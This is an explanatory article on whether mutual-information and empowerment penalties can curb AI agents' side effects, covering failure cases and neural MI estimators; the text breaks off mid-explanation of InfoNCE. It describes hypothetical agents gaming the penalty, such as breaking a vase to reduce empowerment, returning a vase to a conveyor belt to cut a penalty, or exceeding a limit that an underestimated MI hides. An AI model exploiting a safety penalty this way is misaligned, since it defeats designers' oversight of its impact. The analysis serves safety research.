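# Can safety penalties built on estimated mutual information be trusted in high dimensions?

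## What a mutual information penalty is

A mutual information penalty is a term in an AI agent's training objective that penalizes the agent for influencing its surroundings. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here the variables are what the agent does and what happens afterwards. If the outcome depends heavily on the action, MI is high and the agent loses reward, but if things would have turned out much the same whatever the agent did, both MI and the penalty are close to zero. Designers hope that an agent under such a penalty will do its job and leave the rest of the world mostly alone.

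### The side-effects problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and the reward's designer can easily leave out things that matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the now-standard example. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such harm beforehand.

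Software agents raise the same problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) mentions an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Banning all irreversible actions would not work either, because some tasks need them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contrasts breaking the vase with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

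"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) describes several general remedies for side effects. The most obvious is to penalize the agent for changing the environment, compared with either its starting state or the state it would have reached if the agent had stayed passive. Comparing with the starting state gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes people make. Both versions need a measure of distance between states, and the choice of measure can decide whether a spinning fan counts as unchanging or constantly changing.

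They also suggested penalizing an agent's influence, meaning its capacity to cause effects, even before it causes any. A cleaning robot should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. They proposed measuring influence by empowerment, the largest possible MI between an agent's actions and its future state. MI is attractive because it needs only probabilities, not a list of objects to protect, such as vases, or a distance between states. But they wrote that penalizing empowerment in its plain form "would not quite work", because empowerment tracks precision of control more than size of impact. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) repeated the warning in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

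### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The usual model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Capital letters $A$ and $S'$ stand for the action and the next state as random variables.

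Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

It is zero when one value is certain, and it reaches $\ln n$ when $n$ values are equally likely. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after one learns $Y$:

$$H(X\mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln p(x\mid y).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

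$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is never negative and equals zero only when $P$ and $Q$ coincide. (It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.)

MI combines these pieces. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out several equivalent forms for an agent in a given state $s$:

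$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

$$= D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a,s'\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s)\big).$$

In terms of outcomes, MI is high when many different things could happen next and the action largely determines which one does. In terms of actions, it is high when someone who sees the situation before and after can work out what the agent did. The KL form compares the actual joint distribution of actions and outcomes with a hypothetical one in which each action and each outcome is just as common but the two are independent. All three forms give the same number. Logarithms here are natural, so MI is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

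Conditioning on $s$ can make a large difference. Belikov's example is an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in, so $I(A;S)$ is high. But it always takes the same action within each room, so $I(A;S'\mid s)$ is close to zero.

### A noisy switch

Suppose an agent controls a lamp through a faulty switch. It chooses "on" and "off" equally often, and 10% of the time the lamp ends up in the opposite state. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

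| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses "on" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent chooses "off" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An observer who does not know the agent's choice faces a fifty-fifty lamp, with an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. An observer who does know it still has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, and the entropy that remains is

$$h(0.1) = -0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 = 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

The MI is the difference, $\ln 2 - h(0.1) = 0.368$ nats, or 0.53 bits. It would be 0.693 nats for a switch that never failed, and zero for one that failed 50% of the time, since the lamp's state would then be unrelated to the switch's position.

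The KL form gives the same figure by averaging the logarithm of $p(s'\mid a)/p(s')$. This logarithm is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ when the switch works and $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ when it fails, so the average is $0.9 \times 0.588 - 0.1 \times 1.609 = 0.368$. A single event can therefore contribute a negative amount, even though the average is never negative. An agent penalized event by event would lose 0.588 when the switch worked and gain 1.609 when it failed.

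### Empowerment and effective empowerment

MI depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the maximum over every way of choosing:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the communication channel from its actions to what it later senses. This measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it will do. In a deterministic world, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The paper also requires the probabilities to describe what follows when somebody intervenes on the action, so a correlation that comes from a common cause does not count.

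Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which is about AI assistants that try to increase a human's influence over events.

For the noisy switch, empowerment is 0.368 nats, because using the two settings equally often maximizes the MI. An agent that picks "on" 90% of the time has the same empowerment, but its effective empowerment is only 0.146 nats, and zero if it always picks "on". *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes a case with a larger gap, in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent's empowerment is 0.693 nats, since it could split its choices evenly between the two outcomes, but the MI is 0.056 nats if it picks all 100 actions equally often.

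Empowerment is easy to confuse with the MI under a particular policy. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of which has a key. The paper counts the key in that agent's favour even if the agent never chooses to leave. That is correct for empowerment, but the key adds nothing to the MI under a policy that never uses it.

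Definitions also differ in how far into the future they extend. Yang and colleagues use a sequence of $H$ actions and the state at the end of it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a single action and the state at a random later time, with near times more likely than distant ones, as does *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). All these versions are practical because they need only samples of what an agent does under its current policy. Researchers can collect those samples, but they have none from the better policies the agent might have followed. A penalty based on samples of the agent's own behaviour therefore limits effective empowerment, even though the 2016 suggestion named empowerment.

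### The penalty in two forms

Let $R$ be the agent's total reward for its task and $\hat I(A;S'\mid s)$ an estimate of the MI. The agent can maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\hat I(A;S'\mid s),$$

or it can maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat I(A;S'\mid s) \le c.$$

$\lambda$ is the reward deducted per nat of MI, and $c$ is the maximum MI allowed, in nats. At $\lambda = 2$, using the noisy switch's two settings equally often reduces reward by 0.74. With $c = 0.3$, equal use exceeds the limit, so the agent has to favour one setting at least about 73% of the time. Over a whole episode, the designer sums or averages the MI across the states the agent visits.

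Both forms have a precedent in a neighbouring problem. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, wanted agents whose actions reveal little about private facts, such as a program that assigns work shifts without disclosing employees' medical information. They maximized reward subject to a limit on the MI between each action and the sensitive part of the state, then converted the limit into a penalty with a multiplier for each time step. They penalized what an action reveals about the present, while a side-effects penalty targets what an action does to the future, but the optimization problem has the same structure. In both cases, MI is awkward to treat as an ordinary reward because it depends on the whole distribution that the policy produces, not just on the state and the action. The penalty for one action therefore changes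 when the agent alters how often it takes the others.

For convex problems, choosing the penalty weight $\lambda$ is roughly equivalent to choosing the limit $c$. This equivalence can fail for non-convex problems, which include nearly all training of neural networks. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin\epsilon$, exactly at the limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty and minimize $\cos x + \lambda\sin x$, no value of $\lambda$ gives that solution. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the minimizer is $\pi/2$, which violates the limit. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the minimizer is 0, which reduces $\sin x$ much further than the limit requires and makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. When $\lambda$ is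 exactly 1, the two tie.

Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, someone has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to bring a neural network to 50% sparsity (half its parameters at zero) by adjusting a fixed penalty. Another reason they prefer constraints is that other people can check whether a model meets a stated level. For MI, that check is only as reliable as the estimate. If $\hat I$ is too low, an agent can exceed a limit of 0.3 nats while appearing to stay within it.

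### Why the penalty needs an estimate

Calculating the MI of the switch takes a few lines of arithmetic. The same calculation is difficult for a realistic agent, partly because there are too many action sequences to count. An agent with $|A|$ actions has $|A|^n$ sequences of $n$ actions. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent can move in four directions or wait, which gives 3,125 sequences over five steps, almost ten million over ten and about 95 trillion over twenty.

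The number of states also grows quickly. The standard exact method for calculating empowerment, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, requires computation proportional to $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, $K$ steps and $S$ states, according to Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If the state is a black-and-white image of $D$ by $D$ pixels, then $S = 2^{D^2}$, which is more than $10^{120}$ even for an image of 20 by 20 pixels. Mohamed and Rezende used environments with at most 400 states when they wanted exact figures to compare with their approximation.

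Sampling helps with the counting, because effective empowerment is an average and can be taken over observed behaviour. But the average depends on the ratio of $p(s'\mid s,a)$ to $p(s'\mid s)$, and for images, text or the state of a computer system, nobody knows either probability. They can't be estimated by tallying how often each outcome occurs, because in a space that large hardly any outcome occurs twice. Text adds a further problem, since different wordings can describe the same situation. In a grid-world example from Song and colleagues, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a tally would count them as two outcomes. Researchers therefore train a neural network on samples of actions and outcomes and use it to compute $\hat I$, usually as a bound on the true MI.

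### From reward to penalty

Most of these estimators come from work with the opposite aim. Researchers on intrinsic motivation, who study agents that act without any outside reward, introduced empowerment in 2005 as something to increase. Salge and colleagues present it as a formal version of preparedness. They argue that, other things being equal, it is better to have options, and that on this view an agent with no empowerment might as well be dead. Mohamed and Rezende built empowerment-seeking agents that walled off a flow of lava and learned to escape a predator. In a more recent example, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares empowerment with two other intrinsic motives in a small grid world with two unreliable food sources. The empowerment-seeking agent tended to settle near one of them.

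A safety penalty reverses the sign of the MI term, which affects whether a bound on the MI is useful. The reward that Belikov derives from empowerment, for example, is on average a lower bound on the MI. This helps when an agent tries to raise its MI, because the true MI is at least as high as the estimate. But when an agent tries to lower its MI, the bound can fall while the MI stays the same.

Whether such a penalty can be trusted depends on three separate questions. The first is whether MI is the right measure, so that an agent with low true MI really has little influence. The second is whether the estimate $\hat I$ is close to the true MI of a fixed policy, given the available data. The third is whether $\hat I$ stays accurate under optimization, as training keeps changing the policy to reduce $\hat I$.

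## Whether mutual information measures influence, even when it is known exactly

Even if an estimator returned the exact MI every time, a penalty built on it would still assume that an agent with low MI has little influence. In some simple cases an agent has low MI and enormous influence, which makes the penalty unsafe. Cases of high MI with hardly any influence do less damage, but they make the agent give up reward to avoid effects that nobody minds.

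### The button and the scribe

Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button, or not press it, to cut the electricity to a million houses. This counts as only one bit of empowerment, because MI cannot exceed the entropy of the action:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s) \le H(A\mid s) \le \ln|A|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions. With two actions the ceiling is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, and the agent reaches it by pressing the button half the time. A lamp switch that never fails has exactly the same MI.

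An agent that presses the button less often has a lower MI. If it cuts the power to a million houses on 1% of occasions, the MI is 0.056 nats, compared with 0.368 nats for the faulty lamp switch when the agent chooses its two options equally often. At $\lambda = 2$, the penalty reduces reward per decision by 0.11 for the blackouts and 0.74 for the lamp.

Part of the trouble is that the houses all go dark together, so anyone who knows whether one has power knows whether the rest do. A designer could add up the MI between the action and each house and get about 693,000 nats, but this total depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the whole grid counts as one object, the total is 0.693 nats again.

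Amodei and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which someone in the environment records everything the agent does. The notes reveal every action, so $H(A\mid S',s)$ is zero and MI reaches its maximum, even if nobody ever reads the notes. Ten random moves with five options each give an MI of $10\ln 5 = 16.1$ nats, about 23 times the MI for the button.

Computers routinely record what an agent does, which can raise mutual information without giving the agent more influence. Song and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the effective empowerment of three Qwen2.5 language models on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests by calling software tools. In the retail part of the test, where the models completed only 3–7% of tasks, the smaller models had the higher estimates. These smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and got back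 many different error messages. Even a perfect estimator would probably have the same problem, since an error message often reveals which call the agent made.

One reply is to leave the logs out of the penalty. More generally, a designer could minimize empowerment over most, but not all, dimensions of the future, which amounts to a sparse empowerment constraint. This also helps because an agent needs influence over something to do its job. For example, a robot that moves a box has to control where the box ends up.

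Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested a similar exemption for a different kind of penalty, which would exempt the content of an AI's message but still penalize its other effects on the world. They acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous. They also point out that news that an AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy or later AI development, which is a reason to be careful about exempting records.

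Exempting some outcomes fixes the scribe example but not the button example. If the penalty covers the electricity supply, the blackout still counts for at most one bit, and if the designer has exempted the supply, the blackout counts for nothing. The designer also has to decide in advance which outcomes matter, and part of MI's appeal was that it seemed to make this unnecessary.

### Predictable agents

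If the agent presses the button every time, its action has no entropy, so its effective empowerment is zero even though a million houses lose electricity. The same is true of a robot that always knocks over the vase. A safety penalty based on effective empowerment would therefore miss both harms. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the same entropy bound constructively in a writing assistant. If a person's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the person little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well suggest them.

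This loophole is large because agents rarely need to act at random. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one deterministic policy earns the highest possible reward. That policy has zero effective empowerment in every state, so it incurs no penalty and satisfies any limit $c$. It therefore remains optimal under the penalty, however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty may change training by discouraging the agent from trying different actions, but it gives a fully trained agent no reason to spare the vase.

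MI can also be low when the agent does act at random. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives an example with three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, two actions lead to different states, and the MI over one step is 0.693 nats if the agent picks them equally often. Over five steps, most sequences of actions end in the trap. If the agent picks all the sequences equally often, the MI falls to about 0.13 nats, because the outcome is almost always the same. If the trap stood for permanent damage, the MI would fall as the damage became more certain.

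Measuring against a baseline of inaction closes this loophole, because an agent that always presses the button deviates a great deal from what would have happened if it had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world some probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They found that KL divergence was no use for comparing the two worlds, because it becomes infinite when something is certain in one world and impossible in the other, as the start signal is. They thought a bounded divergence might work.

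The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have reached the end of the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

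This incentive disappears if the designer compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. But doing nothing for one step may be terrible. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because its action is compared with that crash. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping is "anything but passive".

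### Penalizing empowerment instead

Empowerment doesn't have the loophole for predictable agents because, as Belikov notes, it does not depend on the policy. An agent standing next to the button has an empowerment of 0.693 nats whether it presses the button always, sometimes or never. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe MI as the factual influence of one variable on another, and channel capacity, which empowerment measures, as the potential influence. They preferred MI for their own purposes, partly because capacity depends on the effects of rare inputs, and sparse data contain few examples of those, but rare inputs may matter most for safety.

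An agent can reduce its empowerment by moving somewhere with fewer options or changing its surroundings so that it has fewer, but not by behaving predictably. Sometimes this reduction is what the designer wanted, as when a robot leaves its bucket of water outside a room full of electronics. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent could also destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it.

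Breaking the vase greatly reduces the agent's total penalty. Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent's only choice at each step is whether to break the vase. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach two states, so its empowerment is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Once the vase is broken, only one state remains and empowerment is zero. Over twenty steps with $\lambda = 2$, the total penalty is 27.7 if the agent leaves the vase alone and 1.4 if it breaks the vase at the first step.

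A penalty on effective empowerment would not create this incentive, because an agent that reliably leaves the vase alone already has an MI of zero. The designer therefore chooses between a penalty that is zero for an agent that always breaks vases and one that may reward the agent for breaking them.

The designer could instead penalize losses of empowerment, so that the agent is penalized for breaking the vase because doing so removes an option. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* considers this idea, with the loss measured against a baseline, and shows how it can fail. In its example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a customer. If the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, the vase will break and the sushi will survive. The agent has lost some possible futures and gained others, so its empowerment could be the same as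 before, and it would receive no penalty for the vase. The paper's own measure, relative reachability, avoids this by keeping track of which states the agent can no longer reach.

Counting final states also leaves out what happens on the way to them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) compares two states with equal empowerment at every time horizon, because the agent can reach the same number of states from each in any given number of steps. The agent has more control over the course of events from one of them, where it can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently, than from the other, where its first choice restricts the second. In another example, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The paper suggests that measuring capacity over whole trajectories might help with such cases.

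Amodei and colleagues knew about the button, scribe and vase problems when they proposed penalizing empowerment, but they still thought the idea worth exploring. They saw in empowerment evidence that a simple measure can capture a very general notion of influence. Agents that maximize it avoid walls and pick up keys without being told to. Amodei and colleagues left it to future research to find a variant that better captures the idea of avoiding influence.

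### Stakes and noise

The lamp and the power grid have the same MI because MI depends only on probabilities. If $f$ and $g$ are one-to-one functions, then

$$I(f(A);g(S')) = I(A;S').$$

The mutual information does not change if we rename "lamp off" as "a million houses dark". Adjusting $\lambda$ cannot fix this, because $\lambda$ scales the penalty equally in both cases.

MI does depend on noise, however, including noise that makes no practical difference. Suppose a robot slides a crate along a floor. It aims for a position $A$, and the measured position is $S' = A + N$, where $N$ is random error. If both are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_N$, then

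$$I(A;S') = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right).$$

When $\sigma_A$ is ten times $\sigma_N$, the MI is 2.31 nats. Halving $\sigma_N$ raises it to 3.00 nats, almost exactly $\ln 2$ more. If all the error comes from the camera that records where the crate stops, a camera with half the error adds as much MI as control over the electricity of a million houses, even though the crate moves just as it did before.

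As the noise approaches zero, the MI in this example grows without limit. With a finite number of actions it can't exceed $\ln|A|$, but it still depends on the noise. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* points out that in a continuous world without noise, empowerment is at its maximum whenever each action leads to a different state, however slight the differences. The paper's simulations therefore include a little Gaussian noise, added by hand and interpreted as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. A safety penalty would require a similar choice of noise level. If the noise is a hundredth of a millimetre, moving a chair by a millimetre and throwing it across the room both count as fully distinguishable from leaving it where it was.

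Armstrong and Levinstein addressed a similar problem by describing the world with a long list of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They treated any two worlds with the same values as equivalent, which stops tiny movements of atoms from counting as impact. They hoped that with millions or billions of variables, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. But this grouping does not weight outcomes by importance, so MI calculated on these variables would still be the same for a small disturbance and a disaster if they were equally distinguishable.

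Weighting outcomes by value accounts for the stakes only if the weights affect the size of the penalty. Leike and colleagues suggested minimizing the "destructive" part of empowerment, for instance the MI between the agent's actions and the change in information or value from the current state to a future one. This would help with the scribe, since the notes in the drawer change nothing of value, but not with the button, because MI does not depend on the size of a loss. If the agent causes a loss half the time, the MI is 0.693 nats whether the loss is one unit of value or a million.

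Other proposals make the penalty grow with the loss. Armstrong and Levinstein propose collecting a large set of utility functions, meant to include roughly everything people care about, and penalizing the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the expected value of any of them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. A function that counts houses with electricity would distinguish the button from the lamp, and better cameras would not change its value. Destroying a vase to remove the option would also be penalized, because the broken vase is itself a loss.

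However, these measures are no longer MI, and someone has to supply the values. A count of options leaves out how good each one is. In an example from Song and colleagues, one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposes attainable utility preservation, likewise concludes that impact "isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment" and defines it by changes in the ability to achieve goals.

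### Common causes and feedback

So far, the agent's actions have caused all the MI, but in data collected by watching an agent, MI may have another source. Suppose an agent managing a building reads the weather forecast and closes the shutters before every storm. Storms come on half of all days, and every storm cuts the power. Shutter closures and power cuts always occur together, so their MI is 0.693 nats, but closing the shutters has no effect on the power supply. Janzing and colleagues explain that a common cause can produce positive MI between two variables even when neither influences the other.

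The natural correction is to condition on the forecast. The agent always closes the shutters when a storm is forecast, so the conditional MI is zero, which is correct here. But if storms were harmless and the agent itself switched off the building's power whenever the forecast was bad, the conditional MI would still be zero, even though the agent now causes the outages. Janzing and colleagues describe the general case, in which one variable is a copy of another and conditioning on the original removes all the information in the copy, however strong the copy's effects are. As with the deterministic policy, conditioning on the state removes false influence from common causes but can also remove real influence.

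To tell the two buildings apart, one has to ask what would happen if somebody set the action from outside. Causal theory writes the resulting probability as $p(s'\mid do(a))$, which can differ from the probability $p(s'\mid a)$ that an observer would record. Ay and Polani's information flow, which Janzing and colleagues describe, is the MI calculated with these probabilities:

$$I(A\to S') = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid do(a))\ln\frac{p(s'\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s'\mid do(a'))}.$$

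The information flow is zero for the shutters, because closing them on random days would not affect the power. For the agent that switches off the power, it is 0.693 nats. But if that agent switched off the power every day regardless of the forecast, $p(a)$ would be 1 for a single action and the information flow would also be zero. Intervening on the action removes false influence, but a constant policy is still not penalized unless the designer uses empowerment or a baseline.

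Feedback raises a related problem when the designer measures MI over a whole sequence of actions and observations. Consider an agent that watches coin tosses and repeats each result at the next step. Over ten steps, with a fixed first action, the MI between its actions and the tosses is $9\ln 2 = 6.24$ nats, though the agent has no effect on the coin. Abel, Bowling and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a known result to separate the two directions:

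$$I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n}\hookrightarrow A_{1:n}).$$

Here $O$ stands for the observations, and the terms on the right are called directed information. The first measures the agent's influence on the environment, and the second measures the environment's influence on the agent. For the coin-watching agent, the first term is zero and the second is 6.24 nats, so a penalty on the first term alone would not penalize this agent.

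Directed information still isn't a full substitute for intervention. It uses only the observed probabilities, which is how *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) distinguishes it from information flow, so a hidden common cause can still make it misleading. Janzing and colleagues add that it can miss strong influence when two processes keep copying each other, because each process's own past already predicts what it will do next.

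Even with interventions, the designer must decide what to hold fixed. Suppose two switches at either end of a hallway control the same light, and flipping either one changes it. If the first switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting the second at random gives no information about whether the light will be on. The information flow from the second switch to the light is then zero, even though every flip changes the light. Holding the first switch in a known position raises the flow to 0.693 nats. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives a version of the formula that fixes such background variables at chosen values.

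An MI of zero may be the right answer when nobody can foresee the effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and ends up voting for the winner. They argue that this should count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung the result, and they would measure only predictable changes. Their argument is reasonable for the breakfast, but it doesn't justify a zero for the hallway light if the agent can see the other switch. The agent can then keep the light off permanently. Because the light would never vary, its MI with the agent's actions would be zero even though the agent controlled it completely.

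Designers of AI agents are better placed than most people who study causes, because they can often replace an agent's chosen action with a random one and observe what follows. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions how far the results of such an experiment apply to the system when nobody is intervening. For example, a building manager's agent that opens and closes circuits at random may create situations that its ordinary policy never would. The experiment can also be unsafe, since somebody has to press the button to learn by intervention what it does. For dangerous actions, the designer therefore needs a simulator that already predicts the consequences correctly.

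## How variational and contrastive bounds work

A variational bound takes the part of the MI that nobody can calculate and substitutes a function that researchers choose or train. The resulting expression stays on one side of the true MI with any function, and a better function brings it closer. Most neural estimators of MI are variational bounds or modifications of them.

The formulas below assume a fixed state $s$ and omit it from the notation. $p(a)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$. $\mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}$ is an average over real pairs, in which the outcome $s'$ followed the action. $\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}$ is an average over shuffled pairs, which combine an action from one occasion with an outcome from another.

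### Guessing the action from the outcome

Suppose an observer sees the outcome and gives each action a probability $q(a\mid s')$ of having caused it. The MI is $H(A) - H(A\mid S')$, and adding and subtracting $\ln q$ gives

$$I(A;S') = H(A) + \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln q(a\mid s')] + \mathbb{E}_{p(s')}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(a\mid s')\,\|\,q(a\mid s'))\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

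$$I(A;S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[\ln q(a\mid s')].$$

This is the Barber–Agakov bound of 2003. The gap between the bound and the MI is exactly the term we dropped, so the bound equals the MI when the observer's probabilities are correct and is lower otherwise. The noisy switch has an MI of 0.368 nats, and the bound is also 0.368 if the observer knows that the switch fails 10% of the time. The bound is 0.331 if the observer thinks it fails 20% of the time, and 0.224 if the observer thinks it fails 1% of the time. If the observer ignores the lamp and always answers fifty-fifty, the bound is zero.

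Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that this bound is often impossible to evaluate, because in their setting the term corresponding to $H(A)$ is the entropy of data such as images, which is unknown. An agent's designer has an easier task, since $H(A)$ is the entropy of the policy.

### Scoring pairs with a critic

A guess $q(a\mid s')$ has to be a proper probability distribution over actions, which is awkward if the actions are long sequences. It is often easier to train a critic, a function $f(a,s')$ that gives any number as a score for how well an action and an outcome belong together. The scores can be turned into probabilities by setting

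$$q(a\mid s') = \frac{p(a)\,e^{f(a,s')}}{Z(s')}, \qquad Z(s') = \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}\big[e^{f(a,s')}\big].$$

If we put this into the Barber–Agakov bound, the entropy cancels and the result is

$$I(A;S') \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[f(a,s')] - \mathbb{E}_{p(s')}[\ln Z(s')].$$

The remaining difficulty is computing $\ln Z(s')$, which requires an average over all actions for every outcome. The next three bounds differ mainly in how they handle this term.

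The Donsker–Varadhan bound uses the fact that the logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Replacing the average of $\ln Z$ with the logarithm of the average can only lower the expression:

$$I(A;S') \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

The two sides are equal when $f$ is $\ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$ plus any constant. In 2018 Belghazi and colleagues used this bound to build an estimator called MINE, with a neural network as the critic and averages over batches of samples in place of the exact averages.

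The guarantee fails when the average over shuffled pairs is estimated from a batch. For the noisy switch, the best critic makes $e^f$ equal to 1.8 when the lamp matches the agent's choice and 0.2 when it doesn't. These cases are equally common among shuffled pairs, so the true average of $e^f$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. But if a batch contains only one shuffled pair, the logarithm is either $\ln 1.8$ or $\ln 0.2$. These average to $-0.511$, so the estimate averages $0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879$ nats, which is more than $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the most that two actions can produce. Bigger batches reduce the error, but Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's sample estimates are neither an upper nor a lower bound.

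Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's bound (NWJ) gets rid of the outer logarithm. A logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines, so for any positive $c$,

$$\ln z \le \frac{z}{c} + \ln c - 1.$$

With $c = e$ this becomes $\ln z \le z/e$, and applying it to $Z(s')$ gives

$$I(A;S') \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[f] - \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Both terms are now plain averages, so a batch estimates them correctly in expectation. However, the critic must also get its additive constant right. Its best value is $1 + \ln\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$, and shifting it by any constant lowers the bound. If a critic for the noisy switch is too low by 1 everywhere, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is still 0.368, but the NWJ bound drops to $0.368 - 1/e$, or almost zero.

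The tangent trick also partly repairs MINE. MINE's training keeps a moving average of $e^f$ across batches, and Poole and colleagues show that the resulting gradients are those of a valid lower bound with $c$ set to that average. A researcher can therefore train the critic as MINE does and then report the tangent-line bound. Neither method is reliable at high MI, though, because the variance of both can grow exponentially with the true MI, as Song and Ermon (2019) prove in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*.

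### Picking the true partner out of a batch

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. Take $K$ real pairs $(a_1,s'_1),\dots,(a_K,s'_K)$. For each outcome, the critic scores all $K$ actions, and the estimate is high if the action that really came before that outcome gets most of the total:

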